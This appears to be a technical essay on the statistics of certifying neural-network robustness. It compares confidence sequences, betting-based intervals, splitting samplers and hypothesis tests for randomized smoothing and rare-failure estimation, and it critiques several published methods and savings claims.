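An ordinary interval, like an ordinary test, has its stated error rate only if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose p and p_c are both 0.001 and α is 5%. An evaluator makes 2,995 draws and certifies the network if none fails. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to 4,744 draws and certifies if at most one has failed. If the network still doesn't pass, the evaluator continues to 6,296 draws and certifies if at most two have failed. Each step alone is a valid 5% test, but the probability of a certificate is 7.6% by the second look and 9.4% by the third. With no limit on the number of looks, the network is certain to pass eventually.

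Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, observe that companies running online experiments often monitor their results in this way. A confidence sequence repairs the problem by making a stronger promise. If I_n is the interval after n draws, then

P(p is in I_n for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The evaluator can now look after every draw and stop for any reason, and the latest interval will still be valid.

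One way to build such a sequence is to divide α among the looks. Voráček computes a new Clopper-Pearson interval only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, 2^k, and allows it an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to α. Between updates, the evaluator keeps using the last interval. Spacing out the updates divides α among fewer intervals, so each can be narrower.

### Betting against each candidate value

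Another construction uses an imaginary gambling game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), and Voráček adapts it to outcomes that are either failures or correct answers.

Take one candidate value, p₀. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each draw, stakes a share q of it on a failure and the rest on a correct answer. The game pays 1/p₀ for each unit on a failure, or 1/(1 − p₀) for each unit on a correct answer. A failure therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by q/p₀, and a correct answer multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀). If p₀ is the true failure probability, the average multiplier is

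p₀ × q/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) = 1.

The game is then fair whatever the gambler bets. If p₀ is wrong, sensible bets make money in the long run, so a large fortune is evidence against p₀.

By Ville's inequality, in a fair game where wealth starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If a gambler quits on reaching 1/α, their expected wealth is at most 1, because no quitting rule can make a fair game profitable on average. Their expected wealth is also at least P/α, where P is the probability of reaching 1/α, so P ≤ α. The evaluator can therefore reject p₀ as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, with an error rate of at most α.

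The gambler also needs a rule for choosing q. Betting the share of failures so far would put everything on one outcome after the first draw, and the first surprise would mean bankruptcy. Voráček instead uses (K + ½)/(n + 1), where K is the number of failures in the n draws so far. The table follows the game for p₀ = 0.5 when the network answers correctly every time:

| Draw | Share bet on a failure | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
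|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 1.80 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1.83 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 0.071 | 1.86 | 26.8 |

With α = 0.05, the limit is 20, so the evaluator rejects 0.5 after the seventh draw. A test with a fixed sample size would need only five correct answers to reject it.

To get an interval, the evaluator plays a game against every p₀ at once and keeps the values whose games have not reached 1/α. The evaluator need not divide α among the games, because the interval excludes the true p only if the game against it reaches 1/α. The bets do not depend on p₀, so the same bets can be used in every game. Voráček also shows that the remaining values always form a single interval, and binary search can find its ends. Ryu and Bhatt's *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal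 Gambling Strategies* (2022) treats the same case with a method that takes constant computation per draw.

Wald's sequential test is a version of this game with a single candidate, p₀ = p_c, and a constant bet, q = p_a, where p_a is the acceptable failure probability. The wealth is the likelihood ratio of p_a to p_c, and the test certifies the network when the wealth reaches (1 − β)/α, slightly below 1/α.

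The failure-free rule is the same betting scheme with q = 0. It stakes all the wealth on correct answers, so the wealth reaches 20 against p₀ = 0.001 after 2,995 draws without a failure, but a single failure reduces it to zero. Voráček's gambler has to learn that failures are rare and needs about 8,060 such draws. However, this gambler can recover from failures, and the evaluator gets an interval whatever the value of p.

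Turning Wald's test into a series of intervals gives the simplest confidence sequence. Howard and colleagues point out that its width never shrinks to zero because it relies on a single alternative. Averaging the wealth over many alternatives solves this, and Voráček's betting rule is equivalent to one such average. One of Howard and colleagues' sequences stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval while the sample size grows 100,000-fold.

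How the interval is constructed matters more when failures are rare. In simulations of an event with 1% probability, a general-purpose bound that ignores the variance gave intervals that were far too wide. A shortcut that plugged in an estimated variance made them too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. A bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes avoided both problems.

### Randomized smoothing as a test case

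Randomized smoothing, the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, comes with a guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that the base network gives the winning class to one copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If p_A is above one half, no perturbation smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is called the certified radius. It covers deliberate attacks on the smoothed classifier as well as random noise, but evaluators have to estimate p_A from samples.

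The failure probability of the base network is p = 1 − p_A. Finding the radius therefore means estimating p, while checking that the radius is at least r means testing whether p is at most p_c = 1 − Φ(r/σ). If σ is 1, radii of 0.5, 1.25 and 2 correspond to critical levels of about 31%, 11% and 2.3%.

The usual procedure runs the base network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A with α = 0.001. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Much of that computation increases the certified radius only slightly. For example, if σ is 1 and p_A is 0.99, the true radius is 2.33. If exactly 1% of the copies fail, the certified radius is about 1.98 with 1,000 copies and 2.29 with 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how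 the number of copies affects the certified radius and applies it to models that process both images and text.

Voráček compared the two tasks on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence. For the verdicts, each method drew samples until they showed whether a preset radius held. For the estimates, it drew samples until the interval for p_A was narrow enough. The table gives the average number of samples per image, including those for an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues that checks only a few preset sample sizes.

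| Task | Betting | Dividing α among looks | Horváth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on radius 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| Decide on radius 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
| Decide on radius 2 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |
| Interval of width 0.03 | 20,918 | 21,513 | 81,080 |
| Interval of width 0.01 | 199,771 | 197,628 | 768,560 |

With the betting method, an interval of width 0.01 took between 92 and 376 times as many samples as a verdict. At a width of 0.03, it took only 10 to 39 times as many. The gap also depends on the network. When Voráček retrained the model and repeated the experiment, the verdicts took 2,206, 1,665 and 3,932 samples. The sample counts are averages across images, and images with p_A close to the required value take far more samples.

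These results use a formula that treats all rival classes as one. A more precise formula uses the probability p_B of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The two-class formula can certify a radius even when p_A is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that intervals for this radius need extra care because they combine several interdependent quantities. Voráček handles this by running one confidence sequence for p_A and another for p_B, dividing α between them. In an experiment with ordinary intervals rather than confidence sequences, switching to the two-class formula raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61, even with α divided.

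*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) bounds the difference between the two classes directly to avoid the loss from dividing α. On CIFAR-10, this raises the share of images certified from 77.4% to 78.0% at radius 0.5 and from 58.2% to 61.4% at radius 2.5.

Liang also reports a share of 53.8% at every radius from 3 to 4.5, where the standard method certifies nothing. This is almost certainly an error. When every noisy copy gets the same class, the largest radius that a valid bound can certify depends only on σ, α and the number of copies. A better method can recover only the part of α that the standard one uses for the runner-up. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, this raises the limit from 1.45σ to 1.50σ, far too little to explain a jump from below 3 to 4.5. The small gains at lower radii are more believable.

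### Choices that remain

A confidence sequence lets the evaluator stop at any time, but the evaluator must still choose when. Stopping as soon as a verdict is reached leaves a wide interval, and after 531 draws with 15% failures, the 99.9% betting interval is still about 0.14 wide. Stopping then also makes the observed share of failures a biased estimate. This bias is most extreme under the failure-free rule, which gives every network it certifies an estimated failure probability of zero.

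An evaluator who wants an estimate can continue until the interval is narrow enough, in absolute terms or relative to p. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) describes how to turn a confidence sequence into a rule for stopping at a chosen relative error. But if the required width is fixed in advance, an ordinary interval may need fewer draws. At 99.9% confidence, an ordinary interval needs fewer than 109,000 draws to guarantee a width of 0.01, whatever p_A is. Voráček's sequences needed almost twice as many on average, because they also had to be valid at every earlier and later sample size.

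Tests also need a limit on the number of samples. If p equals p_c, then with probability at least 1 − α a confidence sequence will never exclude p_c, so an evaluator who waits for a decision could wait forever. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, offer a compromise for evaluators who know roughly how many samples they can take. An ordinary interval allocates its whole error probability to one sample size, while a confidence sequence spreads it over infinitely many. A confidence horizon covers only sample sizes from m to Δm, where the user chooses m and Δ.

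The user also chooses the shape of the horizon. One version is narrower for most of the range, which helps an evaluator who wants to stop early, and another is narrower at the end, which gives a better final estimate. The guarantee is approximate and requires a large m, so it is better suited to smoothing, where failures are usually common, than to a sample with only two or three failures. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) keeps an exact guarantee and tunes the bets for a sample size chosen in advance.

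With splitting, the evaluator must choose the number of particles before the run, and the best number depends on the purpose. A run that stops as soon as it can certify the network gives only an upper bound on p, because some particles have not yet failed. The evaluator can in principle add more runs later without breaking the guarantee. Howard and colleagues construct confidence sequences for a family of distributions that includes the Poisson, so the evaluator could update the interval for ln p after each complete run.

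Huber and Schott suggest a two-phase method for achieving a fixed relative error. A first set of runs gives a rough value of ln(1/p), which is used to calculate how many more runs are needed for the chosen precision. *An estimator for Poisson means whose relative error distribution is known* (2016) reduces the number of runs by replacing loose bounds on the Poisson distribution with an estimator whose error distribution is known exactly. In one example with an allowed error of 20% and a 1% risk of exceeding it, the number fell from 23,249 to about 5,200.

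## What each answer costs in network calls

In the last example, a tighter error calculation cut the number of runs more than fourfold without changing what the evaluator learned. Published comparisons of testing with estimation often include savings of this kind. A test does save calls when the evaluator accepts a coarser answer. But it can also need fewer calls than the estimate it is compared with because it stops early, uses a better sampler, or has a tighter bound, and estimation can use all of these methods too.

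### One limit, five costs

In the table, the estimates are for a failure probability p of 10⁻¹⁰, and the tests use a critical level p_c of 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates have a relative error of 10%, meaning their standard deviation is a tenth of p. The tests cap false certification at 1%, and their call counts are for a network that passes. Each splitting round takes 40 moves and so 40 network calls, as in most of the experiments by Tit and colleagues.

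| Task | Sampler | Rounds | Network calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate to 10% | independent draws | | 10¹² |
| Failure-free test | independent draws | | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Estimate to 10% | splitting, N = 2,314 | 53,300 | 2.1 million |
| Test | splitting, N = 20 | 512 | 20,500 |
| Test | splitting, N = 2 | 64 | 2,600 |

The least demanding test needs almost 400 million times fewer network calls than the most demanding estimate. Most of that reduction comes from splitting, which alone cuts the estimate's calls by a factor of 470,000. Switching from an estimate to a test cuts calls by a factor of 22 with independent draws, about 100 with 20 particles and about 800 with two.

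The failure-free test and the 20-particle splitting test give the fairest comparison of samplers, because they pass a network at 10⁻¹² about equally often. The splitting test uses 2 million times fewer network calls.

### Why two particles cannot measure p

The splitting estimate is p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M, where M is the number of levels at or below zero. With ideal moves, M has a Poisson distribution with mean λ = N ln(1/p). For any number a, the average of a^M is then

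E[a^M] = e^(λ(a − 1)).

Setting a to 1 − 1/N gives an average estimate of e^(−λ/N), which is p, so the estimate is unbiased. For the average of p̂², set a to (1 − 1/N)², or 1 − 2/N + 1/N²:

E[p̂²] = e^(−2λ/N + λ/N²) = p² × p^(−1/N).

Subtracting p² and dividing by p² leaves the relative variance,

p^(−1/N) − 1.

With N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, this is 10⁵ − 1, which is why the standard deviation is 316 times p. M is usually near 46, so a typical run gives an estimate of about 2⁻⁴⁶, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is about 7,000 times too small. Only about 3% of runs give an estimate at or above p.

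For large N the relative variance is close to ln(1/p)/N. A relative error of r therefore takes about ln(1/p)/r² particles. Each particle accounts for ln(1/p) rounds on average, so the run takes about (ln(1/p))²/r² rounds. Independent draws take 1/(pr²) calls. Dividing one cost by the other removes r:

splitting calls / independent calls ≈ t p (ln(1/p))²,

where t is the number of moves per round. Walter derives this ratio and finds that with 20 moves, splitting becomes cheaper once p is below about 10⁻³. The break-even point depends a good deal on t. With 40 moves it is near 4 × 10⁻⁴, and with 1,000 moves it is near 7 × 10⁻⁶.

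### Calls are not time

Unlike independent draws, the calls in a single run of the Last Particle algorithm cannot be batched on a graphics processor. On ResNet50, the test by Tit and colleagues took about 22 milliseconds per call at the lowest noise level. Baluta and colleagues report about 3 milliseconds per sample for batched draws on the same model of processor, using ImageNet networks that included a ResNet50. Each call in the test thus took roughly seven times as long. This slowdown hardly matters against a saving of 2 million, but it could cancel a small saving near the break-even point.

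Walter's remedy is to divide the particles into groups, run each group on its own processor, and add up the counts. Walter tried splitting 1,000 particles into anywhere from one group to 1,000 groups, and the estimates were almost the same as long as each group had at least 10 particles. The groups finish at different times, but by Walter's formula, waiting for the slowest of 100 groups adds only about 13% to the running time when estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% relative error.

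### When the test costs more than the estimate

The cheap tests in the first table are cheap because they may refuse good networks. Suppose the evaluator also wants a network to pass 99% of the time if its failure probability is some stated fraction of p_c. With p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, a 1% cap on false certification and a sample size fixed in advance, the approximate costs are:

| Failure probability that must pass | Independent draws | Splitting calls |
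|---|---|---|
| a tenth of p_c | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 96,000 |
| half of p_c | 6.3 × 10¹¹ | 980,000 |
| nine tenths of p_c | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 42 million |
| (10% estimate, for comparison) | 10¹² | 2.1 million |

A test that must pass networks whose p is half the limit needs about half as many calls as the estimate. If it must pass networks at nine tenths of the limit, it needs 20 times as many calls as the estimate. Even with early stopping, it would still need more calls, because Wald's sequential test saves only a little over half the draws when p is at either of the two values it distinguishes.

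For both samplers, the precision of the estimate determines how close two failure probabilities can be and still be told apart. To separate them with a 1% risk of each kind of error, the evaluator needs a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations from both, so the gap between them must be about 4.65 standard deviations. An estimate with a 10% relative error can therefore distinguish p_c from about 0.63 p_c. A reliable verdict on networks closer to the limit than that requires more precision, and so more network calls, even if the evaluator reports no estimate.

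Huber (2013) uses the same connection in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* to prove a lower bound on the number of draws that estimation needs. An estimator that is reliably within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth can also decide between p and p/(1 + ε)². With independent draws, it therefore needs at least as many on average as Wald's test for that pair, which is optimal at those two values. A test between two closer values can easily need more draws than the estimator.

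### Stopping at a chosen relative error

Estimating the failure probability p to a fixed relative error takes far fewer samples when failures are common. The objection that an estimate takes the same number of samples for every p applies only to a fixed absolute error, such as ±0.0005. To reach a fixed relative error without knowing p in advance, the evaluator can use the failures observed so far to decide when to stop sampling.

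Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, treat the estimation of an unknown average between 0 and 1 this way. Huber gives their stopping rule for yes-or-no outcomes. For a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator draws until the number of failures reaches

1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε²,

and then divides the failures by the draws. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the target is 1,167 failures. The number of draws adjusts itself, averaging about 1,167/p.

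Huber's own rule reaches the same guarantee with about 385 failures. With each draw, the evaluator adds an exponential random number with mean 1 to a running total, R. The evaluator stops at the kth failure and estimates p as (k − 1)/R. The added randomness makes the error easy to calculate. The number of draws up to a failure is a whole number, and its distribution changes shape with p. The sum of the exponential numbers up to a failure is itself exponential with mean 1/p, so a change in p only rescales it. This means pR has the same distribution for every p, and so does the relative error. Its standard deviation is 1/√(k − 2), so stopping at 102 failures gives a relative error of exactly 10%, in the sense of the first table, for any network that can fail.

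At p = 0.05, Huber's rule needs 7,700 draws on average for the 95% guarantee, compared with 23,340 for the older rule. Even if p were known beforehand, the best fixed sample size would be 7,299, so not knowing p adds only about 5% to the number of draws. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) treats Huber's rule as an improvement on the older one. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) gives a newer method that is faster when p is not close to zero.

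These rules change the comparison in the example that Baluta and colleagues use to argue for testing, where the threshold is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.001 and p is 0.3. For a relative error of at most 10% with 99% confidence, the 2013 rule needs about 670 failures. The table compares its average number of draws with that of Wald's test of 0.1 against 0.101:

| True failure probability | Estimate to within 10% | Wald's test |
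|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,200 | 2,100 |
| 0.15 | 4,500 | 8,400 |
| 0.05 | 13,400 | 8,200 |
| 0.001 | 670,000 | 4,200 |

In all four rows the estimate is precise enough to determine the verdict. At p = 0.3 it takes about as many samples as Wald's test and about half the 4,246 that PROVERO takes to return only a "No". At p = 0.15 it takes fewer samples than Wald's test, which needs extra samples at every p because it has to separate 0.1 from 0.101.

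When failures are rare, testing again takes fewer network calls than estimation. The estimator runs until it has counted 670 failures, so it never stops if the network never fails. The test can certify such a network after a few thousand correct answers.

Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) prove that when ε and p are small, any stopping rule that keeps the root-mean-square relative error below ε for every p needs about 1/(ε²p) independent draws on average, the same number as crude Monte Carlo. With a stopping rule, the evaluator doesn't have to guess p, but only a different sampler, such as splitting, can avoid the factor of 1/p.

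### PROVERO's savings recomputed

In the same example, PROVERO uses about 13,000 times fewer samples than an estimation baseline of 55 million. The baseline's sample count comes from a Chernoff bound that allows for a p as large as 1.

That bound is very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for every p, gives (2/η²) ln(1/δ) for the same decision, or 9.2 million samples. The evaluator can reduce this number further by using the threshold. A wrong verdict is most likely when p is exactly 0.1 or just above 0.101, so the sample size only has to be large enough at those two values, where the variance of one draw is about 0.09. The normal approximation then gives just under 2 million samples.

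The baseline's loose bound accounts for a factor of 28 in the published reduction in network calls, and early stopping accounts for the remaining factor of about 460. Early stopping is an advantage when p is 0.3, but the relative-error rule also stops early in that case.

PROVERO's measured savings are less convincing. The last column below gives the sample size an ordinary fixed-size test needs to meet the same two error limits, based on a binomial calculation that is not in the paper.

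| θ and θ + η | Baseline | PROVERO, average | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 553,000 | 20,500 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 and 0.0011 | 55 million | 80,424 | 10,550 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 55 million | 740,000 | 31,600 |

The second row is the setting with the 687-fold saving. An evaluator who draws 10,550 inputs and certifies the network if at most four of them fail has less than a 1% chance of error at either value. PROVERO used almost eight times as many samples, so a better calculation without early stopping gives more than the published saving in this row. Wald's test would need fewer draws still, averaging about 4,600 for a network that never fails.

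The baseline does especially badly here because failures are rare. Voráček notes that the width of a good confidence interval shrinks as 1/√n when there are many failures, but closer to 1/n when there are few. A formula that allows for p = 1 doesn't account for this, so its sample size grows as 1/η² when growth closer to 1/η would be enough.

In the third row, PROVERO's reported average is about 23 times the number of samples in the fixed-size test and about four times the 177,000 that the published formulas give for a complete run. The implementation therefore probably differed from the description, and I would give little weight to the accompanying 74-fold saving.

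The difference matters for slow networks. With θ and η both at 0.01, PROVERO took 20,753 samples and about 1,500 seconds per image on PixelDP, the defence that averages over internal noise. At the same speed, the fixed-size test with 3,100 samples would take under four minutes.

### The four orders of magnitude

Tit and colleagues claim an improvement of four orders of magnitude over the 2018 method of Webb and colleagues. Over a whole run at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the reduction in network calls is a factor of about 3,000, and the two runs being compared differ greatly in precision. The older method usually uses 1,000 particles and keeps a tenth of them each round, so it reaches 10⁻¹⁰ in ten rounds. In the ideal case, its relative variance is 10 × 9/1,000, or 0.09, which gives a relative error of 30%. The two-particle run of Tit and colleagues has a relative error of about 31,600%.

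To match the 30%, the Last Particle algorithm needs about 267 particles and 6,150 rounds of 50 moves each, or about 308,000 network calls. The older method needs about 9 million, because it moves all its particles 1,000 times in nine of its ten rounds. At equal precision, the Last Particle algorithm therefore uses about 30 times fewer calls. The other factor of 100 comes from the extra calls needed for a measurement that the test does not provide.

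Most of the remaining factor of 30 comes from using 50 moves instead of 1,000, which accounts for a factor of 20. Replacing one particle at a time accounts for only about 1.5. The older method could also use fewer moves if fewer were enough. On their small collision-detection network, Webb and colleagues found that 100 moves gave nearly the same estimates as 1,000 when a tenth of the particles survived each round. On MNIST, high accuracy required 1,000 moves, though these were of a simpler kind than those in the 2021 test. Neither paper runs both kinds of move on the same network, so the factor of 20 could come from a better sampler or from a less thorough run.

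## What each answer tells the person who must decide

Whether the cheaper answer is good enough depends on the decision it has to support. Mu and Lim use a sample in which 2 of 30 draws fail, and test it against a critical level of 0.01. Suppose the limit were 0.1 instead. The estimate of the failure probability p is 2/30, or 0.067, which is under the limit, and someone who looked only at the estimate might accept the network. But if p were exactly 0.1, the probability of two or fewer failures would be

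0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ + 435 × 0.1² × 0.9²⁸ = 0.042 + 0.141 + 0.228 = 0.41.

A network whose failure probability p is exactly 0.1 would have two or fewer failures in 30 draws 41% of the time. This probability is the one-sided p-value, and a test at α = 0.05 certifies the network only if it is at most 0.05, so the sample is not adequate evidence that p is below 0.1. With 30 draws, the network would pass only if it had no failures. If the share of failures stayed at one in fifteen, the evaluator would need about 240 draws to certify the network.

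The estimate of 0.067 is still a reasonable guess at p, but the 95% upper bound is 0.195, so p could easily be twice the estimate. Even if none of the 30 draws had failed, giving an estimate of zero, p could still plausibly be as high as 0.095.

### The same sample at other limits

Mu and Lim also describe a test in the opposite direction, where a small p-value is evidence that p is above the limit. Applying both tests to the 2 failures in 30 draws gives:

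| Limit | p-value for "p is below the limit" | p-value for "p is above the limit" | Conclusion at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.036 | above the limit |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.99 | certify |

The usual test refuses a certificate at both 0.01 and 0.1, but there is evidence that the network exceeds the limit only at 0.01. A refusal alone does not show that p is above p_c. For example, the two-particle splitting test usually refuses to certify a network whose failure probability is one hundredth of the limit. An evaluator who runs both tests can report "undecided" separately, so the developer knows to collect more samples before retraining.

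A certificate that a network meets a limit of 0.2 doesn't show whether it meets a limit of 0.1, so an evaluator who publishes a verdict should also publish the counts. Readers can then calculate a p-value for their own limit.

### Which answer suits which decision

A hypothesis test is enough for a single decision to accept or reject a network against an agreed limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes such a rule for a component that recognizes stop signs. The evaluator accepts the component if an upper confidence bound on its rate of missed signs is no higher than the target. In the paper's example, which uses 100,000 test images that all contain a stop sign, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. The developer knows in advance what counts as a pass, so nobody has to agree afterwards on how to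 interpret the result.

Testing two networks separately against a limit is a poor way to rank them. If both pass, the results don't show which is more robust, however different the networks are. If only one passes, the difference may be due to chance. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, a network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹³ passes the two-particle splitting test 31% of the time, so two such networks would get different results 43% of the time.

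Ranking two networks requires an estimate of each one's failure rate and some measure of whether the difference is real. When failures are common enough to find by independent random sampling, testing both networks on the same noisy images can make a real difference easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that network A fails on 30 of 10,000 images and network B on 50. If each network were tested on a separate sample, equally good networks would show a difference this large about 2.5% of the time. Now suppose both were tested on the same images, and 25 of the failures were common to both. Then A alone fails on 5 images and B alone fails on 25. Equally good networks would produce a split this uneven about 0.03% of the time.

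A developer who tracks one network through training also needs estimates. In their robust-training experiment, Webb and colleagues found a decline that a verdict could have hidden. But the estimates must be precise enough to detect the change of interest. If each has a relative error of 10%, two estimates must differ by nearly 30% before the difference is clearly more than noise.

Testing during training adds a risk if the developer releases the first version that passes. If 100 versions are each exactly at the critical level and the developer tests each independently at α = 0.01, the probability that at least one passes is 63%. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version first and then testing it once on new samples.

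Calculating the expected loss from misclassifications requires an estimate of the failure rate, p. If a fleet of vehicles classifies a billion noisy images a year and p is 2 × 10⁻⁷, its operator should expect about 200 misclassifications. Multiplying this by the probability that a misclassification causes an accident, and by the average cost of an accident, gives the expected annual loss. A certificate that p is at most 10⁻⁶ supports a similar calculation, but gives only an upper limit of 1,000 misclassifications. That may be enough to show that the risk is acceptable, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a better camera is worth its price.

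The estimate also has to be precise enough for the target. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) makes this point about the variance of a measured failure rate. An estimate with a standard error of 0.001 may be excellent for a target of 0.05 but cannot support a claim about a target of 0.0001.

### Where the critical level comes from

Tit and colleagues leave the critical level to the user and describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and computation. Mu and Lim use 0.1 by default and treat it as a helper parameter. Neither group bases the level on the consequences of a failure.

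Safety engineers derive a limit from the consequences of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network detects No Entry signs in camera footage of the ground ahead. Because pilots also watch for the signs, a failure of the warning counts as "minor", and aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

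Pai adapts an earlier safety assessment that divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The assessment allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. It assumes that an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit for each taxi operation is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The network does not have to be this reliable on every image. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It misses the sign only if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses a sign in each image with probability q, independently of the other images, the probability of missing it altogether is

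Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7, …, 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of missing a sign down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A system limit of 1 in 5,000 has become a network limit of 1 in 10.

This conversion depends heavily on the images being independent. If a sign is dirty or badly lit, the network may miss it in all 12 images. In the extreme case, the network misses 10% of signs in every image and detects the rest in every image. The network still meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times its allowance. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for checking that a system meets them. The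 check should therefore count missed signs instead of misses in individual images. By the failure-free rule at α = 0.05, that would take about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign.

Pai does not yet set a limit for noise, but suggests splitting the network's permitted error between robustness failures and ordinary errors on new images. The critical level for a robustness test would then be only part of the 0.124.

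Other applications have much stricter limits. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for parts in continuous use at the highest safety integrity level (a standard grade of required reliability) and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for key aircraft components. It also points out that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car whose acceptable rate is once in 10⁹. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 10⁸ images in about 930 hours.

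Limits expressed per hour or per flight apply to whole systems, so someone has to work out the limit for the network. Zhao stresses that this depends on backup systems and human oversight as well as on the network. Zhao also lists DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, among standards that set acceptable risk thresholds, but Pai says it deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software and relies on a rigorous development process. If Pai is right, a developer has to derive p_c from the aircraft's safety assessment.

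Zhao mentions the regulatory principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A manufacturer that follows it must consider further improvements even after passing a test against a limit, and needs estimates to judge how much each improvement would reduce the risk.

### What α does not mean

α is the maximum probability that a network over the limit gets a certificate. The probability that a certified network is over the limit also depends on the test's power and on how many bad networks people submit. Mu and Lim set out the test correctly but then add that α "also represents the failure rate of our conclusion". Many readers would wrongly take this to mean that a certificate issued at α = 0.01 has a 1% chance of being wrong.

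Suppose 1,000 networks apply for certificates, and 900 of them have failure probabilities just over the limit. With α at 1%, about 9 of these pass. If the test's power is 10%, about 10 of the 100 good networks pass too. That makes 19 certificates, and 9 of them, or 47%, are wrong. In general, if b is the share of candidates over the limit and w is the power, the share of wrong certificates is

αb / (αb + w(1 − b)).

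With α at 1%, this gives:

| Candidates over the limit | Power 10% | Power 50% | Power 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 15% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Besides harming the developers of good networks, low power therefore makes the certificates less trustworthy, because a smaller share of them go to networks that deserve one. The table assumes that every bad network is close to the limit, where false certification is most likely. If most bad networks are far above the limit, a smaller share of the certificates are wrong.

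Tit and colleagues allow for the mixture of candidates in a Bayesian formula. Let f(p) be the density of failure probabilities among the cases submitted, and C(p) the probability that a case with failure probability p gets a certificate. Their probability of an unsound certificate is

P(not sound) = ∫ C(p) f(p) dp over 0 < p < p_c + ∫ C(p) f(p) dp over p ≥ p_c.

In this formula, "not sound" means that the network gets a certificate although p is above zero, so the first integral includes networks that meet the limit. Both integrals are shares of all the cases submitted. The share of certificates that go to networks over the limit is the second integral divided by the total probability of a certificate. In the example, this is 0.9% divided by 1.9%, which gives the same 47% as before.

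Tit and colleagues use the formula to derive an upper bound on the share of all candidates that get an unsound certificate. In this example, the bound is 10.9%. But if the good networks all have the same positive failure probability, all 19 certificates are unsound in the worst-case sense.

The evaluator rarely knows f(p) but may know something about it from earlier versions or similar products. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) studies how this knowledge should affect road testing of automated vehicles. Good results from relevant experience can reduce the testing needed, depending on how well that experience predicts the new system's safety, while bad results should always increase it.

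### From one image to a test set

Evaluators usually test many images and report the share that get certificates. In the 2021 experiments, for instance, MobileNet got certificates for 71 of 100 photographs at the lowest noise level. If the 100 photographs are treated as a sample of all those that MobileNet classifies correctly, this result is consistent with a share of about 61% to 80% among all of them. The share that get certificates may also differ from the share whose failure probability is below p_c. Low power makes the certified share too small, and false certificates make it too large.

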